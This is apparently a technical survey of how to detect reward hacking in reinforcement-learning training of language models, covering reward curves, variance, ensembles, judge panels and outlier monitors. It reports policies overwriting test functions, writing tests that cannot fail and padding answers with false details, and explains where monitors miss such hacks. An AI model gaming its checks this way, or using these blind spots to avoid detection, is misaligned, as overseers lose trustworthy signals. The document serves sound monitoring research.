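TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before training. On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model and leaked answers, TRACE's F1 came close to 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE held at about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The researchers also grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The language model correctly identified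 the problem-ID loophole.

The third row of the table shows how TRACE can raise a false alarm. A policy that solves the problem halfway through its output and spends the rest checking will score well above the ordinary honest solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such overthinking could inflate scores. They suggest measuring the inflation by comparing the trained policy with the starting policy on problems known to have no loophole, but they leave testing this correction to future work.

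TRACE also misses cases when the starting policy already uses the exploit, because its threshold is then too high. In the "else" setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy stopped writing reasoning, which left TRACE nothing to cut. A sudden drop in length would have been a useful signal there, though responses in Verma's collapsed bug-repair run also shrank to a few tokens without any hack.

### Whether length moves first

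When the reward favours length, growth in length is itself the hack, because longer answers receive more reward without merit. Length therefore rises with the hack rate and is a coincident signal. It may still rise before quality falls, because the first added sentences can contain useful detail and the padding can come later. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a reward based only on length was successful, which is consistent with this explanation, but they did not measure how many steps separate the growth in length from any later decline in quality.

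For other exploits, response length doesn't consistently rise or fall. It failed to distinguish the hacking run from the clean one in the problem-ID experiment, and a detector based only on length performed poorly in Akter and colleagues' tests, with an F1 of 0.534. TRACE does better, but the evidence shows it changing as hacking begins. On mathematics, the published comparison starts only after the hacking policy's reward has overtaken the clean policy's, so it can't show whether TRACE gives an earlier warning.

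The 30% rule from von Csefalvay would have flagged two of Singhal and colleagues' three tasks, where length grew by 130% and 59%. It would have missed the third, Stack, where length grew by only 27% but still explained nearly half of the reward gain. The rule would also flag any run without reward hacking whose reasoning grew by a third. Growth in length is therefore a reason to run the fixed-budget test on the current checkpoint, but the claim that it gives warning hundreds of steps ahead remains unsupported.

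## Reading reward curves and reward variance

Training optimizes the proxy reward directly, so a successful hack has to show up in the reward curve. Engineers look for three patterns, all of which ordinary training can also produce: a sudden jump, a reward that reaches its ceiling earlier than the task's difficulty should allow, and rollouts whose rewards split into two clusters.

### A sudden jump

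The run_tests() environment is a good example of a reward jump caused by a hack. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3.0. The prompt identified run_tests() as the grading function but didn't say that the policy could replace it, and before training the policy tried to do so in only 0.09% of outputs. In the December 2025 version of the environment, the policy learned to overwrite run_tests() in about 80 to 100 steps in every run. In the later version, it also hacked in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems.

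The rates from the two versions imply roughly the following reward curve, if every output compiles.

| Stage | Correct | Hacks | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20% | near 0 | 1.10 |
| Just before hacking takes off | 35% | near 0 | 1.55 |
| Hacks draw level with correct answers | 35% | 35% | 2.60 |
| After training | 14–21% | 79% | 3.3–3.5 |

The last row comes from evaluation problems, so its share of correct answers is only loosely comparable with those in the other rows. Until about step 80, the reward rises because the policy is solving more problems. After that, the reward climbs several times faster while true performance stops improving and then falls, and the steeper slope is the only sign of this change in the reward curve.

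Reward can also jump because the policy learns the output format. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its problems but puts the answer where the parser can find it only 30% of the time. Its pass rate rises from 18% to 60% once it learns the format, even though it is no better at solving problems. Regrading old rollouts with a more lenient parser would reveal this. Logging each component of the reward separately also helps. In Wong and colleagues' reward, compiling adds at most 0.5, so a jump of 1.0 must involve the tests. Von Csefalvay recommends logging components separately because policies almost always learn them one at a time. Verma lists the components among the first things to check when reward rises and evaluation falls.

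Policies also acquire real skills suddenly, as in one of Wang's household-task runs. A held-out check then rises along with the reward.

The third innocent cause is a change of curriculum. The starting policy solved 20% of Wong and colleagues' hard dataset and 49% of their easy one. Switching from the hard dataset to the easy one would raise the mean reward by 0.87 without any change in the policy. Scoring a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals removes this effect.

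### Attempts that earn nothing

A policy can try to hack for some time before the reward changes. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write access to run_tests() under the same reward scheme. Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained assertions that the policy's own code couldn't pass. Around step 10 the policy went back to solving problems, and around step 25 it returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could never fail. The pattern held for both models across five random seeds.

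A failed hack earns the same reward as a failed solution, so the two look the same on the reward curve. Counting attempted hacks would have given about 25 steps of warning, but only to someone who already knew to look for a rewritten `run_tests()`. It would have helped much less in Wong and colleagues' runs, where attempted and successful hacks rose together.

Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Successful hacks appeared sooner under tighter limits. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking. Similarly, hacking occurred in only 60% of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on the easy dataset. A low, flat reward curve on hard problems is therefore a reason to look for exploits, even though its shape isn't suspicious.

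### Saturation that comes too early

Suppose an honest policy could pass at most a share c of its rollouts, and the observed pass rate is m. If hacks always pass, the hack rate is at least

(m − c) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.6 and m = 0.9, at least 75% of rollouts must be hacks. The least reliable part of this calculation is c, because few engineers know how well an honest policy could do. A clean run on the same problems is the best guide, but a policy can exceed an estimate of c on its training problems by memorising them.

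Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied this kind of saturation. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the mean training reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. Training on just eight mathematics problems, with correct answer checks, gave these results:

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
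|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

The Llama model reached the reward ceiling first and gained the least on MATH-500, a benchmark of held-out problems. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since the reward was sound. When they corrupted the labels of up to 90% of the training problems, the Llama model's reward curves stayed close to one another. The curve is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward is worth learning from.

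The definition also can only be applied after a run ends, because the run's maximum reward isn't known until then. An alarm that runs during training would need a fixed threshold, such as 99% of the highest possible reward.

### Saturation while accuracy collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a clear case of a reward that saturates through hacking. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. For each problem, they sampled 32 rollouts, took the most common answer as the label and gave a reward of 1 to every rollout that matched it. The most common answer is right more often than a single rollout, so at first training on this reward improves the policy.

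On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, held-out accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward jumped and KL divergence rose sharply. By step 1200, the policy answered every prompt with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1". Because all 32 rollouts agreed, the reward was at its maximum on every problem.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, and calls the result reward hacking when that answer is wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on another mathematics dataset. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

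In two of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the reward saturated without a collapse. When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly came close to 1 and settled around 0.9, and held-out accuracy did not fall in three passes through the data. When they trained on the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the reward also approached its ceiling and accuracy did not fall. They suggest that once all the rollouts for a problem agree, the policy has almost nothing left to learn from that problem, so training stops pushing the policy towards giving the same answer to every problem.

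An alarm for early saturation would have fired in both of these healthy experiments. In the experiment that collapsed, the jump came after hundreds of steps, when accuracy was already falling. A small labelled set was much more useful. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on the other test sets.

### Variance of a pass/fail reward

Von Csefalvay calls the standard deviation of rewards within each prompt's group the most important metric for GRPO, and claims that a sudden drop in it often means the policy has found a shortcut. With pass/fail rewards, the variance over all rollouts can't provide the same warning, because it depends only on the mean reward.

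Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and a share h of rollouts exploit the test and always pass. The mean reward is

m = h + 0.2(1 − h)

Each reward is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the variance is m − m², or m(1 − m).

| Hack rate h | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1 |
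| Variance | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Honest successes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

Variance starts at 0.16, peaks at 0.25 when h = 0.375, and then falls to zero, so rising and collapsing variance are two stages of the same hack. A policy that improves from a 20% solve rate to 100% without hacking produces the same rise and fall. Variance depends only on the mean reward m, so plotting it alongside the mean adds no information.

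An alarm that waits for the variance to collapse also goes off very late. Von Csefalvay's example code warns when the within-group standard deviation drops below 0.05. With groups of eight rollouts and an exploit that is equally likely on every prompt, that happens only after more than 97% of rollouts are hacks.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

The total variance is the average variance within each prompt's group plus the variance of the groups' mean rewards across prompts. The overall mean reward determines the total variance but not how it splits between these two parts. In this table, honest attempts succeed 20% of the time on every prompt unless stated otherwise.

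| Situation | Mean | Within prompts | Across prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hacks | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Half the rollouts on every prompt hack | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Every rollout on half the prompts hacks | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| The policy honestly masters half the prompts | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Unlike the mean, the split distinguishes an exploit that works on every prompt from one that works only on certain prompts. But it doesn't distinguish the second kind of exploit from learning to solve the same prompts legitimately. Its practical use is to find the prompts whose groups have gone from mixed results to all passes, so that someone can read those rollouts. Plotting each task's reward separately takes the same idea further.

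An engineer should check which variance the software logs, because only the within-prompt variance shows how much training signal GRPO has left. Small groups also make the split between within-prompt and across-prompt variance less accurate. With eight rollouts per prompt and a true pass rate of 0.20 on every prompt, about 0.02 of the total variance of 0.16 shows up as across-prompt variance by chance.

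### Graded rewards and two clusters

Variance can add information when rewards take values between 0 and 1. Wong and colleagues' environment has an optional reward of this kind, in which the policy earns credit for the fraction of tests its code passes. If honest rewards have variance σ², every exploit earns the same reward, and that reward exceeds the honest average by g, then

variance = (1 − h)σ² + h(1 − h)g²

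Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an exploit earns 1. If 5% of attempts use the exploit, the mean rises only from 0.500 to 0.525, but the variance more than doubles, from 0.010 to 0.021. At 10%, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.032. If honest learning instead raised every reward by the same amount, the variance would stay at 0.010. In this example, the variance is a much clearer early sign of hacking than the mean. A histogram of rewards would also show a second cluster forming at 1.

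Training without reward hacking can also split rewards into two clusters. An attempt that uses the key idea of a problem may pass all its tests, while an attempt that misses the idea passes a few. Outputs that the software can't parse form a cluster at zero until the policy learns the format. A curriculum that mixes easy and hard problems produces a cluster for each. The clusters from a mixed curriculum disappear when the engineer looks at one prompt at a time, but the other two kinds can remain.

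Graded rewards also make zero variance an unreliable sign of success. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, the reward variance fell to zero while the outputs were still random digits with a very poor reward.

### Simple tests and the data they need

A change-point test checks whether a curve has shifted by more than its noise would explain. The noise estimate should account for random variation in which prompts land in each batch. Wong and colleagues' batches, for example, contain 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the policy never solves half of the prompts in the dataset and solves each of the others 40% of the time, the mean pass rate of a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.055. Treating the 256 rollouts as independent would give only 0.025.

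A common change-point test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each step it takes the reading, subtracts a baseline and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it goes negative. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm at a total of five standard deviations, it detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about ten steps. On a flat curve with independent, normally distributed noise, it raises a false alarm about once every 940 steps, or in roughly a third of 400-step runs.

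Reward normally rises in working runs. If the honest pass rate climbs steadily from 20% to 35% over 90 steps, as it might before the hack in Wong and colleagues' environment, this test triggers an alarm by about step 35. An analyst who dated the hack to step 90 would think the alarm came 55 steps early, when it had only detected ordinary learning.

A better version checks whether the pass rate departs from its trend. An engineer can fit a straight line to the last 30 steps, extend it over the next five, and compare the forecast with the observed pass rate. With the same noise, a gap of about 0.10 is three standard deviations. At an honest solve rate of 35%, that corresponds to a hack rate of about 15%. The test needs the pass rate at every step and a record of changes to the data or the reward, so that their effects aren't mistaken for hacking. It will still raise a false alarm when the policy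 suddenly learns a real skill.

The bimodality coefficient is a simple measure of whether rewards form two clusters. It equals (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, with kurtosis defined so that a normal distribution has a value of 3. The coefficient is 0.33 for a normal distribution and 0.56 for a uniform one, and analysts often read values above 0.56 as a sign of two clusters. Any mix of passes and failures scores exactly 1, so the coefficient is useless for pass/fail rewards. In the graded example, with normally distributed honest rewards, it crosses 0.56 at a hack rate between 6% and 7%, or about 17 rollouts in a batch of 256.

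The coefficient also has false alarms of its own, because a strongly skewed distribution with a single peak can score just as high. It needs individual rewards rather than batch averages, and a group of eight or 16 is too small to give a stable value. Pooling prompts fixes the sample size but brings back the clusters from easy and hard problems. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward on each prompt before pooling removes much of that effect. (Subtracting the current group's average would erase any exploit that every rollout in the group uses.)

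After a positive result, someone should inspect rollouts from the upper cluster. At a hack rate of 10%, a random sample of 20 rollouts contains two hacks on average, while nearly all rollouts sampled from the upper cluster in the graded example would be hacks.

### How early the reward moves

Mean reward is a coincident signal of hacking, because each successful hack raises it immediately. The trend test would raise an alarm at a 15% hack rate, before t50 and before hacks outnumber correct answers. But CHERRL's joint rule would trigger at about the same time, and true performance would probably have started to fall already. Variance gives an earlier warning only for graded rewards, where it could reveal a hack at a rate of 5% to 10% if honest rewards are tightly grouped.

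None of the published studies covered here measures how often such alarms fire in runs that never hack. Shafayat and colleagues' healthy runs and Rahman and colleagues' memorising models suggest that saturation alarms would often fire in such runs. A jump or a new cluster justifies reading the highest-reward rollouts immediately, but not stopping a run before someone has read them.

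## Comparing several reward models or judges

A reward curve comes from one scorer, so it can't show whether that scorer is wrong. To check it, researchers can score the same rollouts with other reward models or judges. If the scores move apart during training, at least one scorer has become unreliable on the kind of text the policy now writes. Even if the scores stay close, the scorers may all be wrong in the same way.

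### Why scores should diverge

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, which constrain its scores on similar answers. On other kinds of text, its scores depend partly on chance, through the random starting weights and the order of the data. Models trained on the same pairs should therefore agree on familiar answers and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers, especially those the training reward model overrates.

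Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the scores that k models give the same output. Raw scores aren't comparable, because training on pairs fixes only the difference between two answers to one prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its fit to the data unchanged. They added a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. An engineer with finished models can instead standardise each one against the reference policy's outputs:

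z_i = (r_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where r_i is model i's score for an output, μ_i is its average score for reference outputs on the same prompt, and σ_i is the standard deviation of its scores around those averages. Disagreement is then

s = √[(1/k) × Σ (z_i − z̄)²]

where z̄ is the mean of the k standardised scores. The engineer plots the average of s over a fixed set of prompts. μ_i and σ_i have to stay fixed throughout the run, because recomputing them from current outputs would remove some of the drift.

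### One exploited model or a shared flaw

Suppose model 1 supplies the training reward and three other models score the same outputs. The table gives invented standardised scores for a typical answer.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Disagreement | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| Honest improvement | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
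| Policy exploits model 1 only | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 | −1.0 |
| Policy exploits a flaw in all four | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.16 | −1.0 |

When the policy exploits a flaw that only model 1 has, the mean score is the same as after a real improvement, but disagreement between the models is seven times higher. When all four models have the flaw, disagreement stays at its starting level while quality falls.

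Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, an environment that pairs a biased judge with a clean one. They model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels the true quality and leaves the difference between their biases. It also cancels any bias the two judges share.

The average also hides rare hacks. If 2% of outputs exploit model 1 and the rest look like the first row, average disagreement rises only from 0.16 to 0.18. Counting unusual outputs works better. If the engineer flags every output with more disagreement than 99% of the starting policy's outputs, the flagged share rises from 1% to about 3%, assuming every hack exceeds that threshold.

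### The first ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles as a way to prevent reward hacking. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained from the same pretrained network on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

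They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. When labels were noisy, the mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards did not. With PPO, both of these reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

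Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries.

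The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest model size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not.

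Reward models that shared a pretraining run also shared errors. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own picks 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored them 2.63, and models from different runs scored them 2.35. Comparing only models from one run would have shown less than half of the gap between 2.88 and 2.35. Five reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds are therefore a weaker check than five independent models. Coste and colleagues used ensembles of this kind.

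More varied ensembles also made better training rewards. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs beat the starting policy's outputs 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 85.3% for a single model.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. This supports the idea behind the metric, but it doesn't show that a fall in agreement means harm. Weak penalties allow more drift, and the outcome of that drift depends on the reward model. Among the policies trained on a single reward model, those with the weakest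 KL penalty received both the highest and the lowest scores from a larger evaluation model. The highest was 1.73, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the lowest was −1.78, with a 220-million-parameter one.

### Hacks that every model rewards

Some hacks in these experiments earned high scores from every model in the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the assistant data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. On the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

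Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. There, all the models may extend a pattern in the same wrong direction. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data can become a strong preference for very long ones in every model. This is a serious problem for using disagreement as a warning sign, because disagreement may be lowest where the policy has drifted furthest.

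A larger evaluator can also miss reward hacking if it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The researchers evaluated the policies with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on that data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on it. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. An independent check therefore needs different training data as well as different weights.

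### Training judges against stronger panels

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compares AI judges in the same way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marked as met or not met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not affect training.

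Every 25 steps, they calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39, this exploitation rate is 39%. The rate excludes judge errors that the policy's answers already triggered at the previous checkpoint, so it measures only new exploitation.

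| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup with only one training seed, although 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern when trained on the medical task with the weak judge.

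*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison every 20 steps, using a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a widening gap between their score curves as the sign of hacking, because a fixed bias shifts a curve by a constant. This holds only if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. If the stronger judge scores long answers too low, the gap will grow as answers get longer, even if their quality hasn't changed.

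A panel of judges can also miss a hack when they all use the same rubric. On the medical run with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they graded without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Adding more judges with the same rubric would not have revealed this problem, so some comparisons should leave the rubric out.

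Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per prompt, and calculate how likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. The gap is the average log probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it.

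With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, so it can be used to find a good checkpoint afterwards with little compute. It is an imprecise warning, though, because 100 steps is half the time the medical policy took to reach its HealthBench peak.

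### A penalty changes the signal

Coste and colleagues used disagreement between reward models as a penalty during training, which teaches the policy to avoid outputs on which the models disagree. An alarm only logs the disagreement, without training the policy to avoid it.

With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted reward in the four-model example is 0.31 for the answer that exploits only model 1 and 2.99 for the answer that exploits the shared flaw. The penalty makes the first hack much less attractive and barely affects the second. Over time, disagreement will stay low whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting a flaw that all the models share. Low disagreement then shows only that the penalty is working, not that the policy is safe.

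Training on the ensemble's mean score causes a milder version of this problem, because the policy can gain reward by exploiting any of the models. To use an ensemble for both training and monitoring, an engineer should keep at least one model out of the reward and compare its scores with the ensemble's. That model should come from a different pretraining run or, better, a different model family.

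### Outliers inside one reward model

A single reward model can also provide a warning if it internally represents hacked answers differently from normal ones. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with an information bottleneck, a training objective that compresses the model's representation by discarding information that doesn't help predict human preferences. In this compressed space, answers that GPT-4 labelled as overoptimised usually lay far from the starting policy's answers.

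Their Cluster Separation Index groups the current policy's answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy:

index = Σ (answers in the cluster × distance)

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, it rises to 125. Because the index is a sum, checkpoints are comparable only if each has the same number of answers.

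In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues call this timely detection but acknowledge that the monitor "exhibits some latency". Their stopping rule triggers when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change, so a steady rise would never trigger it.

The later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the clusters with a statistical test. It calculates each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's answers, which accounts for how widely those answers vary in each direction. If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each new answer. The index is the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. About 1% of ordinary answers should fall below that threshold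 by chance.

This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4's ratings of those policies fell late in training. The paper describes the rise as coinciding with the appearance of outliers, which doesn't show that it came before the fall in quality. If the test flags every hack, the index can rise only as fast as the hack rate, so it rises along with hacking, not before it.

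Both indices need a reward model with the bottleneck, because outliers in ordinary reward models did not reliably correspond to hacks. The bottleneck model can monitor a run that trains on another reward model, but it has to be trained first. GPT-4 also checked for known patterns such as excessive caution, off-topic answers and repetition, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar hacks.

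### Many similar models or one independent judge

A full ensemble of k reward models takes k times the compute of one model to train and run. Versions that share most of their weights need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network and achieved a gold score similar to that of three separate models. The shared version needed one training epoch, while each separate model had three. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other options, including adding small trainable parts to a common network and averaging the weights of several models.

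Sharing one network among several scoring layers, or averaging the weights of several reward models, may work well for training rewards but is less suitable for detecting reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even when models had only their pretraining in common, and scoring layers on a shared network have even more in common. Averaging the weights produces a single model, so there is no disagreement to measure. Adding more models of the same kind makes the estimate of disagreement more precise, but it can't reveal a bias they all share.

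A panel of frontier models is more independent but takes many calls. Mahmoud and colleagues use 300 prompts and three judges, which means 900 calls per checkpoint if one call grades a whole answer. A 450-step run checked every 25 steps would take 16,200 calls.

Scoring a sample of answers with a single independent judge is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the standardised difference between the training score and the independent score has a standard deviation of 1 across answers. With 200 answers at each of two checkpoints, the change in the average difference has a standard error of 0.1, so a change of 0.2, or two standard errors, is distinguishable from noise. If each hack raises the training score by two units more than the independent score, a change of 0.2 corresponds to a hack rate of 10%. With 800 answers at each checkpoint, the check can detect a rate of 5%.

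An engineer choosing between five reward models with different seeds and one judge from another family should usually choose the judge. If compute allows both, the engineer can score every batch with the reward models and use the judge to check outputs on which they disagree more than usual. The judge should also check some outputs chosen at random, because the reward models won't disagree more than usual on hacks that exploit a flaw they share. Even an independent judge can miss a hack. In Wong and colleagues' runs, judges not used in training lost accuracy along with the training judge.

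### When disagreement rises

In the invented run used earlier to compare onset rules, true performance peaks at step 80, when the hack rate is 8%. Checking 200 answers every 20 steps would first detect the hack at step 100, when the rate is 14%, which is 20 steps after the peak and 80 steps before t50. Checking 800 answers would detect it at step 80. A larger sample or a more distinctive hack could allow detection before the peak, because the first hacks appear while the policy is still improving at the task.

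The published experiments don't establish a longer lead. Eisenstein and colleagues measured agreement every 2,000 steps and did not identify when a hack began. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the exploitation rate rose along with the weak judge's reward. In tests by Akter and colleagues, disagreement among reward models detected gaming with an F1 of 0.687, better than length alone but below the 0.734 of their own method.

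Disagreement between reward models therefore appears at the same time as the hacking when the policy exploits one model, and doesn't appear when all the models share the flaw. Judges can be compared earlier, before training begins. On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, as determined by the panel's majority vote, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. The policy went on to exploit GPT-4o-mini more, as these error rates suggested, but the rates can't be used to predict when hacking will begin.

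## Finding hacks that affect only a few tasks

Engineers usually plot KL divergence, entropy, length and reward as averages over a whole batch. A large run mixes thousands of tasks from many environments, each with its own files, tools and grader, and only a few tasks may contain a given flaw. The policy can exploit that flaw at every opportunity while the averages barely move.

### How averages dilute a hack

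Suppose a run has 5,000 pass/fail tasks and the policy passes each of them 40% of the time. It then finds an exploit that works on 2% of the tasks, and its pass rate on those rises to 1.00. The mean reward rises by

0.02 × (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.012

A batch of 1,024 independent rollouts has a sampling error of √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,024), or about 0.015, so the rise is smaller than the noise in one step. A batch of 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each contains 1.3 of the exploited tasks on average, and 27% of such batches contain none.

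Averaging over more steps reduces the noise. One pass through all 5,000 tasks produces 80,000 rollouts, which lowers the sampling error to about 0.002. A rise of 0.012 is then easy to measure, but ordinary learning could also cause it, and the mean doesn't show which tasks it came from. Other averages have the same problem. If the exploit shortens outputs from 400 tokens to 50 on the affected tasks, mean length falls by only 7 tokens, and the exploit may add as little as 0.28 nats to KL, as in the earlier example.

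Adding up the components of a reward can also hide a hack. Wong and colleagues trained a policy to write biographies, which they scored on three components. After training without a monitor, the total score looked high, but correctness had fallen from 0.23 to 0.11 while detail had risen from 0.30 to 0.96. The policy was padding its biographies with plausible dates, places and awards that were often false.

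### Testing one task at a time

On a single exploited task, the change is obvious. At the old pass rate of 40%, the probability of 16 passes out of 16 is 0.40¹⁶, or about 4 in 10 million. An engineer who tests 5,000 tasks should expect some unusual results by chance, so the limit for raising a flag has to be stricter than for one test. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the acceptable chance of any false flag by the number of tests. For a 5% chance and 5,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 100,000, and 4 in 10 million is well below it. Testing every task on 20 separate visits would lower the limit to 5 in 10 million, and the result would still be flagged.

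This test has less power on tasks that the policy already passes often. With 16 rollouts, a perfect score can cross the limit only if the old pass rate was below about 0.49. At an old rate of 0.40, even 15 passes out of 16 just misses. On such tasks, the test therefore flags an exploit only once nearly every rollout uses it. Since an all-pass group adds nothing to a GRPO update, the policy must have learned the exploit from earlier groups with mixed results. The flag can still come early for the run as a whole, even if it is late for that task.

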